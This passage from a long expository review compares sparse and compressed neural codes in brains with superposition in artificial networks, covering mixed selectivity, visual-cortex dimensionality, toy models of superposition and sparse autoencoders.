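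This sharing does not require more objects than neurons. The medial temporal lobes have on the order of a billion neurons, which would outnumber objects by at least 30,000 to one. If each object activates 0.54% of these neurons, it activates about five million. These figures favour expansion, and would be compatible with compression only if the region also held vastly more separate variables, such as individual episodes in a person's life. Recordings are too small to settle this directly, since in a sample of 100 neurons, more than half of all objects would activate none at that rate.

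Later studies complicate the idea of a single sparse code. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units (spike trains that each appear to come from one neuron) in 25 patients who viewed ten images from each of ten categories. Decoders trained on some images from a category also recognized the category in new images, so the neurons did not encode the 100 images as 100 unrelated variables. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports a distributed code for five categories among 721 neurons in 24 people. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports evidence of sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and only for items that had raised a neuron's firing at first viewing and that people later remembered.

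### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to combinations of a task's variables, a property called mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures shown in sequence. In one task the monkeys then had to recognize the sequence, and in the other they had to reproduce it with eye movements. Four possible pictures gave 12 ordered pairs, so the two tasks had 24 conditions in total.

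Mixed selectivity can be linear or nonlinear. It is linear if a neuron's response is a sum of separate contributions from the task, the first picture and the second picture. However many such neurons there are, their average responses to the 24 conditions span at most eight dimensions: one for the overall mean, one for the task, three for the first picture and three for the second. A neuron with nonlinear selectivity, such as one that responds to a certain first picture in only one of the tasks, can add another dimension.

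Rigotti and colleagues found close to the maximum of 24 dimensions on trials the monkeys got right, and fewer on error trials. As with the fly's Kenyon cells, a high dimension helps linear readout, because the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the dimension, according to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*. For example, no threshold on a weighted sum of two yes-or-no variables a and b can tell whether exactly one of them is true. But if another neuron's activity is the product ab, the weighted sum a + b − 2ab gives the answer.

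Interpretability researchers offer a different reading. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, treat mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' version of polysemanticity, the tendency of a unit in an artificial network to respond to unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis attributes polysemanticity to a network having fewer units than variables to represent. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, extend this account to brains, arguing that the world most likely contains more variables than any network has neurons. They also cite their earlier finding that linear combinations of units were on average easier to interpret than single units, both in datasets of neural responses and in artificial networks. A rotated local code, which has no more variables than neurons,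 would produce the same result. The published version of their argument, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), refers to "ample evidence" of superposition in neural networks, but the argument for brains still depends on an assumption about how many variables the world contains.

The prefrontal data fit the high-dimensional reading better. Neurons outnumbered conditions by about ten to one, and the task variables weren't sparse, since every trial had a task and two pictures. Compressed sensing also relies on a nonlinear decoder, whereas the prefrontal neurons mix variables nonlinearly, so a linear decoder can read them out. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* lists minimal interference between variables as an advantage of mixed selectivity, while in superposition variables interfere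 because there are too few neurons to keep them separate.

Even if we stretch the superposition reading by treating each of the 24 conditions as its own feature, there are fewer features than the 237 neurons, so the representation is still an expansion. Under this description, exactly one feature is active at a time, and any responses to the conditions, however nonlinear, are a linear mixture of the features. An experiment would need more than 237 conditions before this description could begin to count as superposition.

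Researchers also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats it as the norm and linear mixing as marginal. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others with mixed responses.

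Random wiring doesn't fully explain the mixing either. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from a similar two-picture task. Models in which neurons receive fixed random inputs accounted for only part of the mixed selectivity in the data. The researchers reproduced the observed pattern by rewiring the network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

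### A thousand dimensions in mouse visual cortex

Recordings under 24 conditions can reveal at most 24 dimensions, so a better test of dimensionality needs many more stimuli. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that viewed 2,800 natural images, each at least twice (*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, 2019). They looked for directions in which the responses to the first and second showings varied together. This comparison averages out noise that differs between showings and keeps variation due to the images.

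*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* puts the measured dimension on the order of 1,000 for 2,800 images. With only 32 images, it was about 30. The number of images therefore limits the measured dimension, at least for small sets, and using more than 2,800 might have produced a higher estimate.

The variance along the nth dimension falls roughly as 1/n. If this held exactly over 1,000 dimensions, the first ten would account for 39% of the variance and the last 500 for only 9%. By the measure that Litwin-Kumar and colleagues applied to expansion in the olfactory system, the dimensionality would be about 34. Published estimates of dimensionality can thus differ thirtyfold for the same activity, depending on whether weak dimensions count in full.

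*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *The fractal brain* interprets the decline as a compromise between an efficient code without redundancy and a partly redundant one that resists noise. Other researchers argue that successive stages of the visual system reduce the number of dimensions until only a few are left to guide behaviour. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* objects that earlier studies concentrated on the strongest dimensions and so could not describe the whole code.

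These figures measure the dimensionality of the activity, not the number of variables it carries. The activity of M neurons can't have more than M dimensions, however many variables the neurons carry. In the earlier example of three variables on two neurons, PCA would find two dimensions. Finding about 1,000 dimensions among 10,000 neurons suggests redundancy, but more than 1,000 sparse variables could overlap within those dimensions.

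The 1/n decline is evidence against one simple version of compression, in which many equally strong variables share the neurons through random weights. That version would spread the variance almost evenly over all the available dimensions. Variables of very unequal strength could still produce the observed decline, so the mouse data favour neither compression nor expansion.

### Do individual neurons matter?

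If every brain mixed its variables at random, a neuron in one brain would have no close counterpart in another. Rotating one brain's code, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones, would not make the match any worse. Khosla, Williams and colleagues (2024) looked for such counterparts in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. As Longon and colleagues summarize the findings, both brains and artificial networks have privileged axes, which are neurons or voxels with similar tuning in different individuals or models. (A voxel is a small block of tissue in a brain scan, and its signal reflects the activity of many thousands of neurons.)

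Privileged axes are evidence against purely random mixing, but they don't determine how many variables the neurons carry. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can carry the same three variables however they are rotated. Longon and colleagues also point out that shared axes need not be interpretable, so different networks might have similar arrangements of overlapping features. They consider it uncertain whether brains exhibit superposition at all.

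Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, used a decomposition that depends on the axes, so rotating the data first changes the patterns it finds. It represents each response as a sum of nonnegative patterns with nonnegative weights. In simulations, it recovered known sparse components better than PCA or the ordinary version of the method. They applied it to brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 10,000 images. In the brain's pathway for recognizing objects, they found components for faces, places, bodies, text and food. In a neighbouring pathway, the components included social interactions and hand actions.

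These components are evidence that some directions in brain activity are more meaningful than others. But they don't show how many variables there are, because Marvi and colleagues fixed the number of components at 20, based on an earlier statistical estimate. They got similar results with 10 to 30 components.

### Dictionary learning on brain data

A sparse autoencoder can learn more patterns than its input has dimensions, so it could find more variables than there are measurements. Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, trained sparse autoencoders on brain scans of eight people, with about 10,000 images and 40,000 voxels per person. For each learned pattern, they selected the 0.2% of images that activated it most strongly. They used image labels from an AI model to check whether these images shared one of about 1,300 concepts, such as surfing or an open mouth.

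With measured scans alone, the autoencoders' patterns matched an average of 104 concepts per person. Single voxels matched 42, PCA 20 and nonnegative matrix factorization 19. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals, matched 11. Wasserman and colleagues then added 120,000 responses that a model had predicted for images nobody had viewed in the scanner. With these, the autoencoders matched 219 concepts and ICA matched 207. Most of the autoencoders' lead over ICA therefore disappeared with the added data, though the predicted responses may reflect the model's own features.

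The autoencoders also produced about 9,000 interpretable patterns after near-duplicates were removed, compared with about 6,000 for single voxels. That is well below the number of voxels but far more than the number of concepts they matched, so many patterns must share a concept. The criterion was also lenient, since a pattern passed if half of its top images showed the concept, and a quarter could be enough for rare concepts. The comparisons show that sparse patterns are easier to interpret than voxels, but not that there are more variables than voxels, let alone more than neurons.

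In an area that responds to bodies, 61% of the interpretable concepts were consistent across all eight people, and agreement was better than chance in six of the nine regions tested. The patterns are therefore unlikely to come only from fitting noise in one person's data.

Several other studies use sparse autoencoders to explain brain activity, but take the features from an artificial network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched features from vision models to individual voxels, with similarities of up to 0.76. Lepori and colleagues (2026) used features from language models to interpret brain scans of eight people. *Disentangling Superpositions* aims to remove superposition from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) comes closer to the brain by using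 an autoencoder to analyse an artificial network trained on neural recordings.

Longon and colleagues chose this approach because they thought there was too little scan data to train reliable autoencoders on the brain itself. When they replaced a vision model's units with its sparse features, a linear readout predicted activity in human visual cortex 13.9% better for one model and 3.5% better for another. This suggests that what voxels respond to is closer to the features than to the model's own units, but the improvement could occur whether or not the brain carries more variables than it has neurons.

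A few methods work on neural recordings directly. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* presents software for sparse dictionary learning that recovered the true features of a synthetic dataset. This check is necessary, but it can't be repeated on real recordings because their true features are unknown.

*Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which can separate signals that overlap in a single neuron's firing. It treats the firing rate as a sum of brief responses. Each kind of event has its own response shape, and a sparse list gives the time and strength of each event. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of dopamine neurons, which respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out.

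Two kinds of event and 1,000 time steps give 2,000 possible event strengths to recover from 1,000 measurements of one neuron, which is a compressed sensing problem. In this sense, a single neuron can carry two variables, but it spreads them over time, and they can be recovered only if events are rare and the two response shapes differ enough. This does not establish whether the neurons that receive the dopamine signal can separate the two variables.

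## Word embeddings and toy networks: the same claim about artificial networks

Nobody can list all the variables that a brain area carries, so recordings have not settled whether the variables outnumber the neurons. In a small artificial network, the experimenter supplies the variables and can count them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard University used such networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to show that ordinary training can produce a code with more variables than dimensions. They call the variables features and this way of storing them superposition.

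### Where the hypothesis came from

Researchers proposed superposition in artificial networks before they demonstrated it. The earliest reference to it that Elhage and colleagues know of is work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector (a fixed list of numbers), even if the word has several meanings. Arora and colleagues suggested that this vector may be a sum of the vectors the word's separate meanings would have, so the vector for "bank" would contain a financial part and a river part. They extended this to "atoms of discourse", directions shared by the whole vocabulary. There are many more atoms than dimensions, but each word combines only a few of them. Goh later explored the same idea for other kinds of embedding.

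In the notation of dictionary learning, a word's vector is x = Ds, where the columns of D are the atoms and s is sparse. Compressed signals in a fibre bundle have the same form, but there s describes what is happening at one moment, while in a word embedding it describes how a word is used across all the training text. Two meanings can therefore both be present in a word's vector even if no sentence uses both.

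In a second line of work, researchers examined individual neurons and kept finding polysemantic ones, which respond to unrelated inputs. A natural guess was that the rest of the network can use other neurons' activity to distinguish these inputs, and this guess developed into the superposition hypothesis.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) state the hypothesis in two steps. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activity. The second is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using the many nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. The paper cites three works for the second step, one of which is *Toy Models of Superposition*.

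Elhage and colleagues write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and describe it as very closely related to compressed sensing and to theories of distributed and population codes in neuroscience. Their main claim to novelty is that they demonstrated superposition directly. The demonstration had practical consequences. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe sparse autoencoders as an outgrowth of a hypothesis that researchers first verified in this toy setting.

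In discussing related work, Elhage and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that brain areas compress their sparse codes to send them along a small number of axons. Coulter and colleagues proposed this in 2009, and Isely and colleagues in 2010. Neuroscientists therefore proposed, more than a decade before the toy models, that a few neurons can carry many sparse variables.

The neuroscience work came first, but there is little sign that it influenced the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues trace their hypothesis to word embeddings and polysemantic neurons, and they present the theory of axon bundles as a parallel. The mathematics of compressed sensing had a more direct role. Work by Candès and Tao gave them the intuition that the encoding weights would be "almost orthonormal", which is part of their case for using the same weights to read the features back. They also applied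 the lower bound of Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues to their networks, and they thank Indyk for his advice. The record therefore suggests that the two fields drew on the same mathematics.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also suggests an amendment to the neuroscience. Its toy networks can do some useful computation on features in superposition, so the codes within a brain area could also be compressed to some degree, not just those in the bundles between areas.

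### Two meanings of "distributed"

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have long called codes "distributed", but they haven't always meant the same thing. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two meanings using an example from Thorpe (1989), in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects.

A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each object. Another code uses eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a red triangle by turning on "red" and "triangle". Olah calls this composition. A third code, the most extreme form of superposition, needs only four neurons, because four on/off values have 16 possible patterns and each object can have its own.

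The local code can represent any set of objects at once, but the two smaller codes cannot. The eight-neuron code gives the same activity for a red triangle beside a blue square as for a blue triangle beside a red square. The four-neuron code can represent only one object at a time, and in general no weighted sum of its neurons' activity can detect a colour or a shape.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same resource. M on/off neurons have 2^M possible patterns. If N features can occur in any combination, the neurons must distinguish 2^N cases, so N cannot exceed M. If only one feature can occur at a time, N can be as large as 2^M. Sparse features fall between these extremes. For example, if exactly two of 100 features are active, there are 4,950 possible combinations, which 13 on/off neurons could in principle distinguish. Olah describes this as an informal version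 of a key result of compressed sensing. He does not claim to be the first to distinguish composition from superposition.

### The toy network

Elhage and colleagues generate lists of N features. Each feature is nonzero with probability f, independently of the others, and a nonzero feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The first half of the network compresses the list s into M dimensions, x = As, just as a measurement matrix does. The second half tries to recover it:

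ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b) = ReLU(AᵀA·s + b).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a list of N constants called biases. In the paper's notation, this is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training adjusts A and b to reduce each feature's squared error, weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets. A second network without the ReLU serves as a comparison.

The same weights encode and decode, so this decoder has the measurement matrix from the start, unlike a brain area at the end of a nerve bundle.

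The decoder also works in a single step. It computes how well the input matches each feature's direction, adds the bias and sets negative values to zero. The thresholding circuit described earlier does the same before its neurons begin to inhibit one another. The toy network has no such inhibition, so its directions have to be arranged to make inhibition unnecessary.

The earlier example of three variables on two neurons shows how this works. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so every two of them have an overlap of −1/2. With zero bias, each output is the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two, or zero if that is negative:

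- (1, 0, 0) gives (1, −1/2, −1/2) before the ReLU and (1, 0, 0) after it, which is exactly right.
- (1, 1, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2, −1) before the ReLU and (1/2, 1/2, 0) after it, so the network identifies the right features but at half their strength.
- (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), the same output as for no active features.

Least squares subtracted the mean of the three values from each of them. The toy network does the same, then multiplies the results by 1.5 and sets any negative ones to zero. With one active feature, the multiplication exactly restores its strength, but with two, both come out too weak. If the second feature is much weaker than the first, it disappears. For example, (1, 0.4, 0) gives (0.8, 0, 0).

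As in the earlier example, L1 minimization with nonnegative values recovers both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) exactly, so the one-step decoder misses information that the two neurons carry. No decoder can recover lists with all three features active, so even perfectly spaced directions don't guarantee recovery.

### What the ReLU adds

An even smaller case, two features in one dimension, isolates the effect of the nonlinearity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works it out for features that are either 0 or 1. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the single neuron carries x = s_1 − s_2. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). It makes an error only when both features are active, because they then cancel out. If each is active with probability f, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains is

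R² = 1 − f/(1 − f).

This is 0.89 when f is 0.1 and 0.99 when f is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

The best linear decoder explains only half the variance, however sparse the features are, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of x. For either feature, half of that variance is signal and half is interference. This is the smallest case of Jaeger's limit on short-term memory, with two features sharing one neuron.

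A weighted sum can thus read a feature poorly even when a slightly more powerful decoder recovers it almost perfectly. This matters for neural recordings too, because experimenters often fit a linear decoder to test whether neurons carry a variable.

Sharing the dimension reduces error only when the features are active rarely enough. With sharing, the total squared error averages 2f², since both outputs are wrong whenever both features are active. A network that uses the whole dimension for the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of f, so sharing is better when f is below one half. If that network instead outputs the second feature's average value, which a bias allows, its error falls to f(1 − f), and sharing is better only when f is below one third.

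### What training finds as features become sparser

In their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest, as principal component analysis would. The ReLU network did the same when all features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The most important features were the last to share dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

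When f is small, nearly all the lists that contain anything contain a single active feature, so the average error depends mostly on these cases. The active feature affects every other output in proportion to the overlap of their directions. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes the interference without adding error. If it is positive, the output shows a feature that isn't there. A negative bias can remove small positive interference, but it also weakens the features that are present. A network can therefore overlap many directions when features are sparse, provided that most of the overlaps are negative or small.

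The change from ignoring a feature to storing it can be abrupt. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each active with probability f, and the second has I times the importance of the first. With no bias, ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of I·f/3, because the mean square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Storing the features in opposite directions causes no error unless both are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the average loss is (1 + I)·f²/6. Storing both is better if f < 2I/(1 + I), which is about 0.18 when I is 0.1. As f falls below this threshold, the better of these two solutions switches to one with quite different weights.

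Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they saw sharp transitions in trained networks as well as in calculations like this one. In the calculations, though, they compared only a few candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported an exact solution for two features in one dimension without a bias, and found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly. He also found another solution, in which two important features that are often active point in the same direction, so the network outputs a blend of the two.

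The phase boundary in compressed sensing marks where a decoder starts to fail on random weights, whereas the one in the toy network marks where training starts to find a different set of weights. Elhage and colleagues find the parallel "suspicious" but do not derive one boundary from the other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarizes work by Scherlis and colleagues on a toy network with a quadratic nonlinearity, where the exact condition for superposition is high kurtosis rather than sparsity. Features can share dimensions if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare large values, exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. An on/off feature meets this condition if it is active less than about 21% of the time.

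### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study the arrangement of the directions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

D_i = ‖a_i‖² / Σ_j (â_i·a_j)²,

where a_i is feature i's direction and â_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In the 120-degree arrangement, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so three features fill two dimensions.

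The values clustered at a few simple fractions. Besides 2/3 for triangles, these included 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). The shapes often occupied separate sets of dimensions at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks stored almost exactly two features per dimension, as opposite pairs.

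Geometry probably explains that plateau. In M dimensions, at most 2M directions can avoid positive overlaps, and M opposite pairs reach this limit. A network that stores more than 2M features therefore has some positive interference. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. For on/off features, a bias of −0.45 would remove this interference exactly if the squared length of each direction rose to 1.45, but a feature with a value of 0.5 would then be reconstructed as 0.28. The trained pentagons make a smaller correction, with a slight bias and slightly longer directions.

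Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neatness of these shapes is partly specific to their model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU network forms many small shapes. The basic result is more secure, because researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all reproduced it. But these networks are trained only to copy their input, and their features are sparse because the experimenters made them so. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

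### Learned directions compared with random ones

Most of the brain models used random weights, while the toy networks learn theirs. This difference matters because the best weights depend on the decoder.

Suppose 200 on/off variables share 100 neurons and ten are active. With random directions, interference has a standard deviation of about √(10/100) = 0.32, by the earlier estimate for one-step reading. A threshold of one half then misreads about 11 of the 200 variables. If the variables instead form 100 opposite pairs, errors occur only when both members of a pair are active. This happens in an average of 0.23 pairs per list, so about one variable is misread for every two lists. With a one-step decoder, the learned arrangement of opposite pairs therefore produces about one twenty-fifth as many errors as random directions.

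Random directions are better than opposite pairs when the decoder is more powerful. As given earlier, nonnegative L1 minimization can recover up to 55 active variables from a random code of this size. With 55 active variables in a code of opposite pairs, about seven pairs would have both members active, and these would cancel out. No decoder could recover them, because the encoding destroys the information.

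Opposite pairs are a very poor code by the usual standards of compressed sensing, because the two directions overlap as much as possible. If values could be negative, no decoder could distinguish 1 on one feature from −1 on the other. The pairs work because the features are nonnegative and rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues derive a theorem from compressed sensing which says that accurate recovery requires M to grow at least as K log(N/K). The theorem assumes that the weights roughly preserve the length of every sparse list, the same property that Charles and colleagues proved for memory networks. Opposite pairs violate this assumption with two active features, and triangles violate it with three, so the theorem doesn't cover these arrangements once that many features can be active.

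Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments on such networks by Lecomte and colleagues. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity kept them there. As with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, polysemantic neurons alone don't show that features outnumber neurons.

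Interference also makes trained networks easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small changes to the input that would most disrupt the output. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with an important one, and their effects add up. The brain models dealt mainly with random noise, whose effects tend to average out.

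Elhage and colleagues also see their work as different from the neuroscience they had read because it makes the chance of features being active together a central concept. This does distinguish it from older discussions of distributed codes, in which a population often represents one stimulus at a time. But compressed sensing models of the brain also make this concept central, since the number of variables active at once determines how many neurons the code needs.

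### How many dimensions each decoder needs

The toy networks don't give a general formula for how many dimensions a ReLU decoder needs. The number depends on how the features behave, and a ReLU can't return negative values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* collects much firmer results for a simpler decoder, the linear map, and a more complex one, L1 minimization.

One of these, by Garg and colleagues (2026), concerns a single linear map that must read every feature to within an error ε. It must succeed for every possible list with at most K active features and values between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the encoding and the decoding weights. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order K²·log N/ε² is enough. They also proved that, for a fixed error below one half and K no larger than the order of log N, the width must be at least of order

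(K²/log K)·log(N/K).

So the width must grow almost as the square of K, the number of active features, whereas L1 minimization with suitable weights needs a width only on the order of K log(N/K). Both results hold for every sparse list, so the difference comes from the decoder. With either decoder, the total number of features, N, can still grow exponentially with the width if K stays fixed.

Suppose ten of a million features are active. L1 minimization then needs about 170 dimensions, by Donoho and Tanner's formula for typical lists. Reading on/off features in one step with a threshold needs about 1,100, by the earlier formula 8K ln N. For a linear map to work on every list, it is enough that no two directions overlap by more than ε/K, since the interference from ten features then can't exceed ε. With ε = 0.5, random directions meet this condition at about 22,000 dimensions.

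The increase from 1,100 to 22,000 dimensions is needed to guard against rare lists in which all the interference has the same sign. It does not come from giving up the threshold, because at 1,100 dimensions the linear reading is already within one half of the true value for every feature in a typical list. The number of dimensions a network needs therefore depends on its decoder and on whether it can tolerate occasional failures. The toy networks are trained on average error, which gives little protection against such rare lists.

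### When features occur together

Most of these experiments use independent features, but real features are often correlated. A picture that contains fur, for example, is likely to contain ears. Elhage and colleagues tested this with features that were always active together and features that never were. The networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was room. They placed them side by side when there was less room, because positive interference does little harm between features that are active at the same time. When there was even less room, they merged each correlated group into a single direction. Features that were never active together tended to end up opposite each other.

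In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of network on real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example records which of these words appear in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are known exactly, as in the original toy model, but their correlations come from the text.

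In these networks, interference often helped. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so when both words were present, each strengthened the other's reading. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone. In real passages, its reconstruction accounted for more than half of the word's variance, because the band members' surnames and other related words raised the reading for "Beatles". The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false readings.

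The reading for "Beatles" is thus partly an inference from the words that tend to occur with it. Random directions can't help in this way, because the directions for two related words are as likely to overlap negatively as positively. L1 minimization doesn't help either, since it assumes only that few variables are active and ignores which ones tend to occur together.

Networks relied on correlations most when they had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. If each of N features has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to N. For a projection onto the M strongest principal components, they add up to only M. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning into groups such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added the weight penalty.

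The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, although no month's direction was at right angles to all the others. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. Because linear superposition relies on correlations, it resembles the efficient coding of natural images more than compressed sensing. If two variables always have the same value, one neuron can carry both and a linear decoder can read both perfectly, but there is only one independent variable.

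Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words belonged to each kind in a network with 800 dimensions, using a recovery threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 passed the threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. Linear decoding therefore recovered fewer words than the network had dimensions, and adding nonlinear decoding raised the total to nearly six words per dimension. The threshold is lenient, but the result suggests that the toy model's central claim holds in data with realistic correlations, even though the neat polygons don't appear there.

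A circle or a map in a network's activity isn't necessarily a sign of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell the direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once, so that the inputs had no correlations to exploit. The cities' representations formed a map of the country. A linear decoder could estimate the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to from these representations, with an R² of 0.98. The map needs only two variables, north-south and east-west position, which a network with more than two dimensions can hold without overlap.

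## Reading features back out of trained networks

In the toy networks, the experimenter chose the features and could check the output against them. In a trained language model, a researcher can record the M activities of one layer at every word of a text, but doesn't know how many features those activities represent, which direction each feature has, or which features are active at a given word.

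Isely and colleagues studied nearly the same problem for a brain area at the end of a nerve bundle, which has to learn sparse variables from compressed activity alone. Unlike the brain area, a researcher studying a trained network can record every unit in a layer without noise, and can change the activity to see how the model's output changes. But the researcher also wants to know what each variable means, while the brain area only needs variables that later stages can learn to use. Another difference is that the sending area held its signals in uncompressed form, while nobody has found a layer of a language model that holds its features that way.

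### One objective, two ways to find the lists

Researchers usually read features out of a trained network with a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this method directly to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first record the layer's activity x for a large body of text. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero, giving N values called latents. A decoder multiplies the latents by a second matrix, D, to estimate x. Training adjusts both matrices to make the estimate accurate while keeping the sum of the latents small. After training, column j of D is the proposed direction of feature j, and researchers work out what the feature means from the passages that activate latent j most strongly. Researchers must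 choose N before training, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 times M as typical choices.

Leaving out a constant in the decoder, the two objectives are:

- Dictionary learning: minimize Σ_p ( ‖x_p − D·s_p‖² + λ·‖s_p‖₁ ) over D and every list s_p.
- Sparse autoencoder: minimize Σ_p ( ‖x_p − D·z_p‖² + λ·‖z_p‖₁ ) over D, W and b, where z_p = ReLU(W·x_p + b).

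Isely and colleagues used the dictionary-learning objective for their receiving area, with fibre activity as x. The autoencoder minimizes the same quantity but must compute every list with one fixed formula, so it can't adjust each list freely.

Iterative methods, such as the thresholding circuit described earlier, correct a list repeatedly, so a strongly active entry can suppress competing entries. The autoencoder computes each latent from x in one pass, and no latent can affect another. For a layer with 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,896 directions, the encoder needs about 13 million multiplications per word, whereas an iterative method that multiplies by D and its transpose at each of 100 steps needs about 2.6 billion.

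### What the single pass costs

Statisticians call this kind of shortcut amortised inference, because the formula is learned once and reused for all later inputs. The accuracy lost by using the shortcut is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this form must have such a gap if two or more variables can be active at once, even when compressed sensing guarantees that the lists are recoverable.

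The example of three variables on two neurons shows why. If values are nonnegative, L1 minimization recovers every list with at most two active variables. Suppose a latent should return the first variable's value as ReLU(w·x + b). Whenever the first variable is active, the output must equal its value regardless of the values of the other two, so w must be at right angles to both of their directions. But those two directions span the plane, so w must be zero, and the latent can't respond to the first variable. If only one variable is ever active, the latent can work, because w then only has to avoid a positive dot product with the other two directions.

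O'Neill and colleagues measured the amortisation gap on synthetic data with 16 variables, eight measurements and three active variables. They paired each learned feature with a true one and averaged the correlations. When they trained encoders directly on the true lists, an encoder with an extra layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the single-pass encoder. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the lists, iterative sparse coding matched the true lists more than 10% better than the other methods. Its dictionary was also about 10% more accurate than the autoencoder's. Sparse coding did better for nearly all the numbers of variables and measurements they tried, and its lead was largest where recovery should be possible according to compressed sensing theory. The gap was larger still in a test with 1,000 variables, 200 measurements and 20 active variables.

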